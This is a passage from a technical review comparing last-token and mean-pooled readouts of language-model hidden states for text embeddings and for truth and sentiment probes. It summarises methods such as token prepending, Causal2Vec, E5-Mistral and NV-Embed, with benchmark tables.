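Here p is the placeholder's position and n is the last position. In the next layer, all the text's tokens can attend to position p and so draw indirectly on later tokens. Fu and colleagues stop the copying after layer 8 in LLaMA-2 7B, run the remaining layers as normal, and use the last-token readout with a one-word prompt.

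Token prepending raised PromptEOL's sentence similarity score from 70.03 to 77.19 and took only 4% more time. But the higher score comes from layer 27, where *ReverseEOL* reports 74.88 for PromptEOL alone, so token prepending accounts for only about 2.3 of the 7.2 points.

When Fu and colleagues put the placeholder after the text, where the text's tokens cannot attend to it, the score was 75.54, so most of the remaining gain depends on those tokens having access to the summary. With three better prompting methods, the gains for LLaMA-2 7B were only 0.4 to 2.0 points. The benefit on other tasks is uneven. *ReverseEOL* tested the method with PromptEOL on 32 MTEB datasets, where it added 2.0 points for LLaMA-2 7B, 1.2 for the 13B model and nothing for Mistral-7B.

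### A summary for every sentence

Ding and colleagues argue that one vector is too small to summarise a long document. Their method, hierarchical token prepending, splits the text into sentences and puts a placeholder before each. Between layers, the state at the end of each sentence replaces the state at that sentence's placeholder. A second set of placeholders at the front of the text receives copies of these sentence summaries, so every token can attend to a summary of every sentence. The embedding is the mean of the resulting states at a chosen layer.

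This table averages their scores on the seven shorter retrieval datasets. The times are relative to the plain mean with Mistral-7B.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2-1.5B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 20.35 | 19.85 | 12.41 | 1.00 |
| Echo, mean | 21.11 | 20.34 | 13.74 | 3.45 |
| Token prepending, last token with PromptEOL | 7.84 | 27.41 | 10.37 | 1.04 |
| Token prepending, mean | 19.83 | 24.49 | 11.33 | 1.15 |
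| Hierarchical, mean | 24.82 | 25.94 | 14.65 | 1.18 |

The hierarchical method scores higher than the plain mean for all three models, while a single summary token lowers the mean's score for two of them. Ding and colleagues chose the layer for the prepending methods using validation data, which may account for part of the gain.

On the long documents, the hierarchical method averaged 28.5 for Mistral-7B and 35.7 for Gemma2-9B, only one or two points above the plain mean. A single summary token with mean pooling scored 26.9 for Mistral-7B, about the same as the plain mean, but only 18.5 for Gemma2-9B. The argument that one vector is too small therefore fits Gemma2-9B much better than Mistral-7B.

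The hierarchical method is a poor choice for short sentences. It scored 53.64 on sentence similarity with Mistral-7B, compared with 64.46 for echo embeddings and 67.89 for PromptEOL.

It also improved NV-Embed-v2 by 1.6 to 2.2 points on three retrieval datasets. That model already has bidirectional attention, so its early tokens weren't missing any context. The summary tokens must help this model in another way, perhaps by providing a compact description of each sentence that other tokens can attend to. This may also explain part of their benefit in causal models.

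### A summary from a second model

*Causal2Vec* takes the summary from a separate model instead of copying it from the main model's final position. A small encoder with bidirectional attention and 110 million parameters first processes the text. A small trained network then converts the mean of the encoder's states to the size of the main model's token vectors. The method places the resulting vector, called the contextual token, before the text and runs the main model with its causal mask. The embedding concatenates the main model's final-layer states for the contextual token and the end-of-sequence token.

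Unlike echo embeddings and token prepending, this method needs contrastive training on labelled data, in this case about 1.5 million public examples. With Mistral-7B it scored 66.10 on the full English MTEB, while LLM2Vec trained on the same collection scored 64.80. It also took only 49 milliseconds per text on texts of about 2,000 characters, compared with 48 for the ordinary model and 101 for echo embeddings.

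The contextual token improves scores modestly. On 30 MTEB datasets, a trained Mistral-7B scored 64.84 with the last token alone, 65.44 with the contextual token added to the input, and 65.85 when the embedding included both tokens' states. Token prepending scored 64.93 in the same setting, almost the same as the last token alone. Removing the causal mask as well slightly lowered *Causal2Vec*'s score for all three models tested.

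The contextual token's state also made the embedding less sensitive to the text's ending. Adding irrelevant text at the end lowered the score by 4.90 points, compared with 6.15 for the ordinary last token. But the joined vector has twice as many numbers, so it takes more storage. Averaging the two states keeps the original size and scored 65.55, so most of the gain from using both states depends on the larger vector.

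*Causal2Vec* shows that an early summary can help the last token a little after training. It doesn't report a mean over the text's tokens, so it doesn't show whether the summary would help the mean more.

### Is the weakness in the averaging or in the states?

The clearest evidence about the states comes from tasks that don't require averaging over the text. BehnamGhader and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the states of individual words, for example to divide sentences into phrases. For LLaMA-2 7B, accuracy on this task fell from 88.23% with the causal mask to 78.24% without it, then rose to 91.61% after the filling-in step. Later context therefore improves the states themselves if the model learns to use it.

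Repetition also helps mean pooling more than the last-token readout. In the experiments by Springer and colleagues, it raised Mistral-7B's score by 9.2 points with mean pooling but by only 4.1 points, to 36.60, with the last token. The last token already had access to the whole text, so repetition could improve only the states it draws on. Mean pooling gains more because it uses the early states directly.

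Missing context is only part of the problem. On the 15-task subset, the best readout for LLaMA-2 7B scored 47.85 with the causal mask and 48.00 after mask removal and the filling-in step. It scored 53.55 with only the contrastive step and 58.97 with all three steps. Access to later tokens therefore added 0.15 points without contrastive training and 5.42 points with it. The early states may have contained useful information about later tokens before contrastive training, but in a form that had little effect on cosine similarity until training made it more prominent.

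*ReverseEOL* supports the same conclusion. Adding a pass over the reversed text raised the sentence-similarity score of echo embeddings by 3.9 points, about as much as it raised PromptEOL's. If the reversed pass only supplied missing context, it should have helped echo embeddings much less, because their states already draw on the whole text.

On these benchmarks, an unweighted mean beats both the last token and an average weighted towards the end when every position can see the whole text, so averaging itself does not appear to be the main weakness. With causal attention, earlier token states lack later context, which a second copy of the text or bidirectional attention can supply. The states are also poorly suited to cosine similarity, and only the contrastive training step substantially improved this.

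## Which readout wins after training for embeddings?

After contrastive fine-tuning, the two readouts usually score within a point or two of each other on MTEB, compared with a gap of 13 points in Mistral-7B before this training. Results are mixed on which one scores higher under the causal mask. Without the mask, the mean scores about the same or higher. Developers mostly pair the causal mask with the last token and bidirectional attention with the mean.

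### How training makes the last state a summary

Let u be a text's embedding, d⁺ that of a matching text and d⁻ that of a single non-matching text, all scaled to length 1. Apart from a correction that keeps u at that length, a step of contrastive training pushes u in the direction

(p⁻/τ) · (d⁺ − d⁻)

where p⁻ is the probability that the softmax in the loss gives to the non-matching text. In the earlier example, with τ = 1/20 and similarities of 0.8 and 0.7, p⁻ is about 0.12 and the factor in front is about 2.4. Anything that d⁺ and d⁻ have in common cancels. If both texts are about the same drug, the push contains only what separates the text that answers the query from the one that doesn't.

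If the non-matching text had a similarity of only 0.4, the factor would be below 0.01, so the step would change almost nothing. Developers therefore search for hard negatives, which are non-matching texts that resemble the query.

The readout determines which states receive this push. With the last-token readout, u is the final state hₙ, so hₙ receives the whole push and the other final-layer states receive none. Training still changes the earlier positions' states in lower layers, because the last position uses their keys and values. It can therefore change both what the last position attends to and what information the earlier positions provide. With the mean, every final-layer state receives 1/n of the push directly.

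Adding an end-of-sequence token makes it easier for the model to learn to summarise the text at the last position. All positions share the same weights, but the end token has its own starting vector, which is the same for every text. Training can tie the summarising to that vector without disturbing how the model processes ordinary words. Springer and colleagues also trained this vector.

Without an end token, a model may learn to summarise its input at whatever token usually comes last in the training data. Musacchio, Semeraro and Glavaš (2026), in *Mind Your Special Tokens!*, found this problem in models that embed images together with text. They removed the final punctuation mark and line break from the inputs to three published models that use the last token without an end token. Accuracy on retrieval and on questions about images often fell by as much as 30 percentage points.

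They then trained their own versions of the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Most of the training inputs ended in a line break. The scores below are the percentage of retrieval queries for which the top-ranked candidate was correct.

| Readout | Ending intact | Punctuation and line break removed |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, no end token | 61.2 | 41.1 |
| Added end token | 61.4 | 58.6 |
| Mean, causal mask removed | 62.8 | 62.1 |

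Varying the endings during training also made the version without an end token more stable, but it mostly scored lower than the version with one.

### E5-Mistral

E5-Mistral, which Liang Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, made this approach popular. They kept Mistral-7B's causal mask, appended an end token and used that token's final-layer state as the embedding. According to Tang and Yang, the training set had 1.8 million examples.

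GPT-4 generated many of the examples by first proposing embedding tasks and then writing queries, matching texts and hard negatives for them. These examples covered far more kinds of task than public datasets do. *NV-Embed* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2024) later used the same two-step method with an open model to generate 120,000 examples for 60,000 tasks.

Each query also begins with an instruction that describes the task, such as "Given a web search query, retrieve relevant passages that answer the query". Because the instruction comes first, the causal mask allows every later state to depend on it, including the state at the end token. The same sentence can then have one embedding for search and another for judging sentiment. Documents get no instruction, so a search system can embed them once and reuse the vectors for different search tasks.

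E5-Mistral, a causal model with a last-token readout, scored 66.63 on the English MTEB. In a comparison by Springer and colleagues, the best open BERT-type model scored 64.64 and the best earlier GPT-type model scored 60.63. E5-Mistral therefore showed that a causal model with this readout could outperform bidirectional models, but not that the readout was responsible, because it also had a stronger base model and new training data.

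### Last token against mean under the causal mask

Springer and colleagues trained Mistral-7B several times on the same public data and changed only the input, the readout or the mask. They used batches of 2,048 examples and trained small added matrices instead of all the weights. These are the scores on the full English MTEB, with the causal mask in place except in the last column:

| Task | Plain, last token | Plain, mean | Echo, last token | Echo, mean | Plain, last token, mask removed |
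|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 76.57 | 76.26 | 77.43 | 77.00 | 76.70 |
| Clustering | 45.78 | 42.68 | 46.32 | 44.94 | 45.94 |
| Pair classification | 86.37 | 86.31 | 87.34 | 87.73 | 88.15 |
| Reranking | 56.71 | 57.58 | 58.14 | 58.30 | 57.23 |
| Retrieval | 54.87 | 53.75 | 55.52 | 55.11 | 54.96 |
| Similarity | 82.03 | 81.53 | 82.56 | 82.52 | 82.42 |
| Average | 63.98 | 62.96 | 64.68 | 64.22 | 64.23 |

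With plain input, the last token now leads by 1.02 points. Clustering, which makes up 11 of the 56 datasets, accounts for about 60% of this lead, and retrieval accounts for about 30%. The mean is still ahead on reranking.

Repeating the input adds 1.26 points to the mean-pooled readout and 0.70 to the last-token readout. The last token's gain is harder to explain, since it could already attend to the whole text and training could have taught it to use that. Springer and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The last position may be weakened by the earlier states it attends to, which lack later context. Or training may not fully make up for how bad the last token's embeddings were beforehand.

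The run without the mask partly tested the first idea by giving the earlier states access to later context, and the last token recovered 0.25 of the 0.70 points. But removing the mask also disrupts the model, so the small gain doesn't rule the idea out. As for the second idea, a good start doesn't decide the result, since the plain mean started 13 points ahead of the last token and finished behind it.

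Lee and colleagues got the opposite result in a larger comparison, also with Mistral-7B. They trained the model in two stages, first on retrieval data and then on a mixture that included classification, clustering and similarity tasks. They later repeated the comparison with better training data. The table gives MTEB averages for the last token, the mean and two readouts that add a trained layer.

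| Training | Mask | Last token | Mean | Latent attention | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval stage | Causal | 60.06 | 62.32 | 63.39 | 63.11 |
| Retrieval stage | Removed | 62.68 | 64.00 | 64.18 | 63.27 |
| Both stages | Causal | 66.50 | 68.13 | 68.47 | 68.16 |
| Both stages | Removed | 67.85 | 68.97 | 69.32 | 69.10 |
| Both stages, better data | Causal | 70.85 | 71.38 | 71.61 | 70.60 |
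| Both stages, better data | Removed | 71.63 | 71.71 | 72.31 | 71.61 |

The mean beats the last token in every row, including those with the causal mask. After both training stages on the original data, it is ahead on all six main task types, even clustering, where Springer and colleagues had found the last token's largest lead. Lee and colleagues attribute the result to recency bias in the end token's state.

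Mean pooling's lead over the last token shrinks as training improves. It falls from 2.26 points to 1.63 and then to 0.53 with the causal mask, and from 1.32 to 0.08 without it. One would expect this if training gradually makes the last position a better summary of the text, although each score comes from a single training run.

The scores for the better data also contain a mistake. The last-token and self-attention readouts have results identical to two decimal places in clustering, pair classification and classification, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake. The last token's task scores under the causal mask average 70.60, not the published 70.85. Mean pooling leads either way, but small differences in those two rows are unreliable.

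Removing the causal mask improved the last-token readout more than the mean-pooled one in all three comparisons. After the retrieval stage, for example, the gains were 2.62 and 1.68 points. This supports Springer and colleagues' first idea. The last token can attend to every position with or without the mask, so its gain must come from better states at the other positions.

Musacchio and colleagues provide a third comparison under the causal mask, and there the mean did much worse. These scores are for inputs with their endings intact, from models trained on inputs without trailing line breaks:

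| Readout | Classification | Questions about images | Retrieval | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End token, causal | 58.3 | 55.5 | 63.1 | 81.7 |
| Mean, causal | 56.7 | 45.5 | 58.2 | 80.3 |
| Mean, mask removed | 58.7 | 54.5 | 62.3 | 83.6 |

The order of the input probably explains the ten-point gap on questions about images. The image tokens come before the question, so under the causal mask their states are the same whatever the question is. Averaging mixes the few states that reflect the question with many that don't. Once the image tokens can attend to the question, the mean scores nearly as well as the end token. Musacchio and colleagues recommend the mean as the default, but only with the causal mask removed.

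### Does an extra trained layer help?

Lee and colleagues worry that a plain mean dilutes the states of key phrases. Their remedy, latent attention, changes each state before averaging. The layer holds 512 learned vectors. Every final-layer state attends to these vectors and becomes a weighted blend of them, a small feed-forward network processes the result, and the readout averages over the tokens:

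O = softmax(QKᵀ)V

Here Q contains the text's final-layer states, and K and V are both the list of learned vectors. Because that list is the same for every text, the layer processes each token separately and can't compare one phrase with another. It can still give some kinds of states more influence on the average by producing larger outputs for them.

Latent attention beat the plain mean in all six rows, but the gain was only 0.2 to 0.6 points without the mask. A self-attention layer, in which the text's tokens attend to each other once more, gave no reliable gain. Lee and colleagues find this unsurprising because the model already has many such layers.

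Tang and Yang tested whether differences of this kind are statistically significant. They trained Mistral-7B on 1.4 million public examples with five combinations of readout and mask. Their baseline was the end token with the causal mask. The other four used a trained network to combine the states of either the last layer, as in NV-Embed, or all layers.

Tang and Yang left out the plain mean. Under the causal mask, they considered it biased towards early tokens and cited earlier reports of poor results. Without the mask, they relied on Lee and colleagues, who had found that a trained layer does better. Neither reason is strong. Lee and colleagues had also found that the mean beat the end token under the causal mask, and the trained layer's advantage over the mean was well under a point. Tang and Yang's study therefore can't show which of the two standard readouts is better. It uses averaging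 only in the all-layer network without the mask, which takes the mean over tokens in each layer as its input.

The table shows the baseline's scores, multiplied by 100, and the other combinations' differences from it. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

| Readout | Mask | Similarity | Classification | Retrieval | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End token | Causal | 83.02 | 72.44 | 53.94 | 45.03 |
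| Trained, last layer | Causal | +1.29* | −0.35 | +1.02 | −0.76 |
| Trained, all layers | Causal | +1.18* | −0.33 | +1.35 | −0.17 |
| Trained, last layer | Removed | +0.95* | −4.83 | +2.13 | −4.93* |
| Trained, all layers | Removed | +1.66* | −1.43* | +2.26* | −2.46* |

Under the causal mask, a trained network clearly improved only sentence similarity. Removing the mask as well improved retrieval but harmed clustering. For Lee and colleagues, however, removing the mask improved clustering with mean pooling. Their score after both training stages was 52.80 without the mask and 51.58 with it.

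The significance test ranks the differences on individual datasets by size and checks whether gains and losses balance. A loss of 1.43 in classification is significant and a loss of 4.83 is not, presumably because the smaller loss is more consistent across datasets, while a few datasets may account for most of the larger one. The test does not measure how much the scores would change if Tang and Yang trained the same model again.

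Some of the results didn't carry over to a smaller model. With Qwen2-0.5B, the all-layer network without the mask again scored higher than the end token on similarity, by 3.72 points, and lower on classification, by 3.93. But the two differed by less than 0.2 points on retrieval and clustering.

### When removing the mask does harm

Most of the evidence for bidirectional attention comes from Mistral-7B, whose performance drops unusually little when its causal mask is removed. Two 2026 studies used Qwen3-0.6B, and neither found a benefit.

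Rastogi and Saravia (2026), in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about a text without generating any words. For example, given a review of a backpack with a ripped strap, a model might have to pick the review's main topic from options such as price, delivery and product quality. Their model reads the text, the question and the options in one prompt. It takes one vector for the question and one for each option, maps them into a shared 256-dimensional space, and scores each option by cosine similarity.

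Each of these vectors can be either the last state in its stretch of text or the mean of the states in that stretch. Rastogi and Saravia trained all four combinations on 15 public datasets, with and without the causal mask, and also tested them on five datasets not used in training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Question / options | Familiar datasets: causal | Mask removed | New datasets: causal | Mask removed |
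|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last / last | 82.0 | 77.1 | 78.0 | 66.2 |
| Mean / last | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.7 | 71.3 |
| Mean / mean | 81.8 | 78.3 | 76.8 | 70.7 |
| Last / mean | 81.8 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 64.4 |

Under the causal mask, the readout hardly mattered on familiar datasets. The layout of the prompt makes this likely, because the review comes before the question, so every state in a mean over the question has access to the whole review. On new datasets, using the last token for both did best, by 1.2 points or more.

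Removing the causal mask lowered accuracy in every case, by up to 11.8 points. It also changed which readout was best. Without the mask, averaging over the question raised accuracy on new datasets by 5 to 6 points, consistent with the pattern in LLM2Vec. Rastogi and Saravia suspect that the model couldn't adapt its states to the new direction of attention, but they didn't test whether longer training or more trainable weights would help. They trained each version only once, so the small differences under the causal mask are uncertain.

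The same study suggests that contrastive training doesn't produce an all-purpose summary. Qwen3-Embedding is a version of Qwen3 trained for search with last-token states and cosine similarity, the same combination that Rastogi and Saravia use for their questions and options. As starting points, the four-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-Embedding and ordinary Qwen3 both reached 85.9% on familiar datasets, but on new ones the embedding model reached 86.9% and ordinary Qwen3 reached 88.9%.

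Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval*, trained Qwen3-0.6B to recommend products. The model turns a customer's recent purchases into one vector and each product's description into another. On three sets of Amazon reviews, a baseline with mean pooling ranked the customer's actual next product among the ten most similar to their purchases for 3.9%, 1.1% and 4.9% of customers. A version with an end token did so for 6.7%, 3.5% and 9.7%.

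Xu and colleagues present this as evidence for the end token, but the baseline also used separate models for customers and products, while the end-token version used one model for both. They report elsewhere that sharing the model helps on its own, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the large gain comes from the readout. Removing the causal mask didn't consistently improve their results and often made them worse.

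Giving the last position one more step of computation before the readout improved the end token slightly and took little extra compute. The model first processes the customer's history without an end token, then takes the last hidden state as an additional input vector, followed by the end token. In the full system, this raised the success rate by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, and further steps brought no measurable gain.

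### What current models use

Recent models follow two patterns:

| Model | Attention | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| E5-Mistral (2023) | Causal | End token |
| GritLM-7B (2024) | Bidirectional | Mean |
| NV-Embed-v2 (2024) | Bidirectional | Mean after a trained layer |
| Qwen3 Embedding (2025) | Causal | Last token |
| Compass-Embedding v4 (2026) | Causal | End token |
| Giga-Embeddings (2026) | Bidirectional | Mean |

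The online retailer Shopee built Compass-Embedding v4 for product search in Southeast Asian languages. Ueareeworakul, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compass-Embedding v4* that a causal model must use the last token. That claim is too strong, because the mean did well under the causal mask in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Keeping the mask is still useful in practice, because it lets Shopee's system store the keys and values of an instruction and reuse them for every query that begins with it.

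*Giga-Embeddings* (Kolodin, Krasnoperov and colleagues, 2026) presents three embedding models for Russian, English and other languages. The models replace the causal mask with bidirectional attention and average the token states. The two smaller ones use the Qwen3 architecture, so developers have built both last-token and mean-pooled embedding models on Qwen3.

### Why leaderboard ranks don't settle the question

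Models on the MTEB leaderboard differ in much more than their readouts. E5-Mistral scores 66.63, SFR-Embedding-Mistral 67.56 and SFR-Embedding-2R 70.31. All three use a causal mask and the last-token readout, and the two SFR models started from E5-Mistral's weights. Additional training thus produced a range of 3.7 points, larger than any difference between the last-token and mean readouts in the comparisons by Springer and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues.

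The second version of NV-Embed kept the readout and mask of the first, but changes to the training data raised its score from 69.32 to 72.31. For classification and clustering, Lee and colleagues paired each text with another from the same class instead of with the class name, and this change alone added 1.5 points. Many developers also train on the training portions of MTEB's datasets, so a high score can partly reflect training on the same tasks.

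In August 2026, Kolodin and colleagues compared their models with leaderboard scores and warned that differences in prompts and settings make the comparison only a rough guide. Two of the models are close in size:

| Model | Attention and readout | English | Russian | Multilingual | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | Causal, last token | 74.61 | 70.13 | 69.45 | 80.07 |
| Giga-Embeddings 3B | Bidirectional, mean | 71.93 | 74.56 | 63.89 | 76.93 |

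The model with the last-token readout leads by 2.7 points in English and trails by 4.4 in Russian. Each model uses the same readout in both languages, so the readout alone can't explain the reversal. The training data is a more likely cause, but part of the data for Giga-Embeddings is not public.

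## Which readout detects truth and sentiment better?

In the most direct comparison, probes detect truth slightly better from the last token than from the mean and may detect sentiment slightly better from the mean, but no gap exceeds 0.016 AUROC. Token position matters more when a text continues after the words that make it true or false.

### Why a poor summary can make a good probe

As untrained Mistral-7B's classification scores on MTEB suggested, a state that makes a poor embedding can still contain a label clearly, because a probe needs only one direction that separates two classes. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much the choice of direction matters in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. From one set of last-token states they computed a whole family of directions:

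w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the average state of the positive texts minus that of the negative ones, Σ is the covariance matrix of the states within each class, and I is the identity matrix. If λ is very large, w points along Δμ. A smaller λ gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary widely.

Suppose true and false statements differ on average by 1 in one coordinate and by 2 in another, with standard deviations within each class of 0.5 and 10. The plain mean difference gives the second coordinate twice the weight of the first, so noise from the second coordinate dominates the score. If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the AUROC is only 0.57. With λ = 0, the weights are 4 and 0.02, and the AUROC rises to 0.92.

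The effect in real models was similar. Across three models and two concepts, the best direction reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference alone reached 0.60 to 0.89 on the same states.

A few directions can be enough to classify sentiment. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) averaged the token states of each tweet in two small Qwen2.5 models. They reduced each average to eight scores, one each for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust, using directions computed on a different dataset. A classifier that used only these scores told positive from negative tweets with 88.7% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger one. Probes on the full state were more accurate.

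### The same texts with three readouts

Sadeghi and Becker compared readouts in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer just below the middle of each model. For truth, they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with common false answers. Each text was a question followed by one of its reference answers, of which 2,585 are true and 3,297 false. For sentiment, they used the first 120 words of 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive.

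They computed the directions on half of the data, chose the best λ for each readout on a quarter, and measured the AUROC on the remaining quarter. No question appeared in more than one part. The three readouts worked as follows:

- Last token: they computed the direction from last-token states and applied it to the last token.
- Mean: they averaged the states over the answer or the review and computed a new direction from these averages.
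- Max pooling: they kept the last-token direction, applied it to every token and took the highest score.

The last two columns give the difference from the last-token AUROC.

| Concept | Model | Last token | Mean | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Llama | 0.957 | −0.016* | −0.051* |
| Truth | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.007 | −0.092* |
| Truth | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.013* | −0.101* |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | +0.006 | −0.043* |
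| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | +0.015 | −0.078* |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | +0.009 | −0.054* |

An asterisk marks a difference that remains significant after Holm's correction for the 18 comparisons Sadeghi and Becker made. The correction requires stronger evidence when a study makes more comparisons.

The mean-pooled readout detected truth less well than the last-token readout in all three models, and the difference was significant in Llama and Gemma. It detected sentiment better in all three, but no gain was significant after correction. Before correction, the 95% intervals for Qwen and Gemma were just above zero. The final test had only 500 reviews, so the mean could still have a small real advantage for sentiment.

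Because the AUROC is already close to 1, these differences look smaller than they are. In Qwen, mean pooling cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs of reviews from 3.2% to 1.7%. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, the three gains for sentiment correspond to 1.4 to 2.8 points of accuracy, and the three losses for truth correspond to 1.0 to 2.2 points.

Two design details probably favoured the mean. For truth, Sadeghi and Becker averaged only over the answer, so every state in the average had access to the question. An average over the whole text would also have included the question's states, which are identical for every answer. For sentiment, the 120-word limit cut longer reviews off mid-sentence, where the last state mainly predicts the next word.

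### Why the max-pooling result says little about token-level probes

Max pooling did worst in all six cases, but the direction used for scoring came only from last-token states. States at other positions have different averages and vary in different ways, so this direction can give a name or a comma a high score for reasons unrelated to truth. Max pooling can then use that token's score for the whole text. A true answer and a false one that begin with the same words also have identical states for those words. If both answers' highest scores fall there, the two answers get the same score.

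A fair test of token-level probes would require estimating the direction from states at all positions. Sadeghi and Becker note that they did not do this. They also tried max pooling with directions computed from mean-pooled states. It never beat the last token, but those directions weren't fitted to individual tokens either.

Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues found in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) that max pooling can do well when the classifier is trained on max-pooled vectors. In Llama 3.2 1B, max pooling tied for the best accuracy at recognising six emotions, with 78.8%, compared with 68.3% for the last token. It worked best with classifiers built from decision trees, which split the data at thresholds and so can use extreme values.

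### From the last token to the exact answer

Early truth probes mostly used the last token. According to Di Palma and colleagues, these included the probes in Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 study, which helped establish the method. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) describes probes on TruthfulQA that read the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units within an attention step, at the last token of each question-answer pair. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports training 1,024 preliminary probes, one for each attention head of LLaMA-2-7B-chat, to find the best place to read. All of them used the last token, on the grounds that it aggregates the information in the sentence. These studies compared many layers and heads but not different token positions.

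In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used patching to examine which token positions affect a model's judgement of whether a statement is true. Patching means running a model on one text while replacing a chosen state with the matching state from another. Their prompt had two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced one state at a time with its counterpart from a prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which made the statement true, and measured how far the model's answer shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

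In LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of states had a large effect. The first was at the city's name and probably represented the city. The second was at the statement's final word and the full stop after it, and Marks and Tegmark concluded that these states represent whether the statement is true. The third was at the end of the prompt and contained the model's answer.

They then trained their probes on the full stop, which is the same token in every statement. At the final word, the largest differences between states sometimes reflected the word itself, so all statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false. The pattern was less regular in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the full stop had this role for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations.

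Statements of this kind end with the word that makes them true or false, such as "Canada", so the experiment cannot show whether truth becomes readable at the end of a statement or just after the decisive word.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models answer questions freely, so an answer could continue past the decisive word, as in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". They call "Hartford" the exact answer, meaning the tokens that must change to make a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. They trained a separate probe at each position to detect wrong answers and chose the best layer for each. This table gives the AUROC for trivia questions (TriviaQA), a test of gender bias (Winobias) and mathematics problems.

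| Position | Mistral-7B: trivia | Bias | Maths | Llama-3-8B: trivia | Bias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last token of exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Probing the exact answer worked best throughout, beating the last generated token by as much as 0.18, but by only 0.02 for Llama on trivia. The signal was already strong at the end of the question, weakened as the answer began, peaked at the exact answer and rose again, though less, towards the end of the response. A probe can't detect whether a particular answer is right before the model has written anything, so the early signal probably reflects whether the model is able to answer the question.

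The results fit the last token's recency bias, since the text after the answer has little to do with whether the answer is right. Orgad and colleagues did not test probes on averaged states, so the results don't show how the mean would have performed. Using the exact answer also requires finding it in each reply, which they did by prompting another model. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) later adopted the idea, focusing on the exact answer and on the key tokens of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital".

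### When only the final token differs

Some truth probes take the difference between the vectors of two texts, one with "Yes" after the claim and one with "No". The two texts share every state except the last, as do "The film was not good" and "The film was not bad", so averaging only divides the last-token difference by the number of tokens. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, confirmed this on 5,030 short factual claims, where the last-token and mean-pooled differences had a cosine similarity of 0.99999.

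Dividing by the number of tokens does no harm if all texts are equally long, but the median prompt had about 18 tokens for the short claims and about 195 for film reviews. The same evidence therefore gives a vector roughly a tenth as large for a review, and a threshold that works for one length can be wrong for another.

Gorbett and colleagues compared the two readouts on 15 models and five datasets. Switching from mean pooling to the last token raised the AUROC of mean-difference probes by 0.022 and left that of logistic-regression probes unchanged. It also reduced the share of false claims that the probes of two different models both classified as true, from 11.0% to 9.1% for mean-difference probes and from 12.2% to 8.8% for logistic-regression probes. With logistic regression, mean pooling apparently ranked the claims just as well as the last token but led to worse thresholds.

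### Training a probe on the false words

A probe can also learn which words make a statement false. The post *Try training token-level probes* reports a small experiment of this kind with Qwen2.5-0.5B. The language model Claude wrote about 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. One wrong answer was "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is London." A second Claude model marked the false words in the wrong answers, which produced usable labels for about 100 pairs. The probe was trained to output 1 at the marked tokens and 0 at all others.

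The researcher trained one probe on the mean, one on the last token, and one on all tokens, each labelled by whether its answer was right. The mean and last-token probes did about equally well. The all-token probe did badly because the early tokens of an answer contain no information about whether it will turn out to be false. Estimating a direction from all positions is therefore unlikely to help unless the labels fit the individual tokens.

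On new answers in the same format, the token-level probe mostly gave high scores only to the false words, while the other probes spread their scores over the answer. The token-level probe also beat the mean probe at classifying whole statements, although it was trained on only 114 statements and the mean probe on more than 600. This comparison is weak evidence because the two probes had different test sets and the researcher used the test data to choose a training setting. On statements in another format, the token-level probe mostly failed.

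The causal mask also limits this method. In "The human heart has two chambers", the wrong word is "two", but the hidden state at that token doesn't depend on "chambers". The sentence could still turn out to be true, for example if it continued with "main arteries". A probe can detect the error only at a later token, unless a question before the statement makes clear what is being counted.

### How models gather sentiment at commas

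Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that models store the sentiment of a passage at tokens with no sentiment of their own, such as commas, full stops and some nouns. They traced how GPT-2 small continues texts like "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". At the final position, attention draws directly on "horrible" and "hated", and also on the second "movie", where earlier attention steps have already gathered their sentiment.

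Tigges and colleagues next studied Pythia-2.8B, a larger open model, with short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. The model had to predict whether one of them would feel excited or nervous about an invitation. They measured the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two words. They then replaced the value vectors at chosen tokens with those from a story with the opposite preferences, keeping the attention weights fixed.

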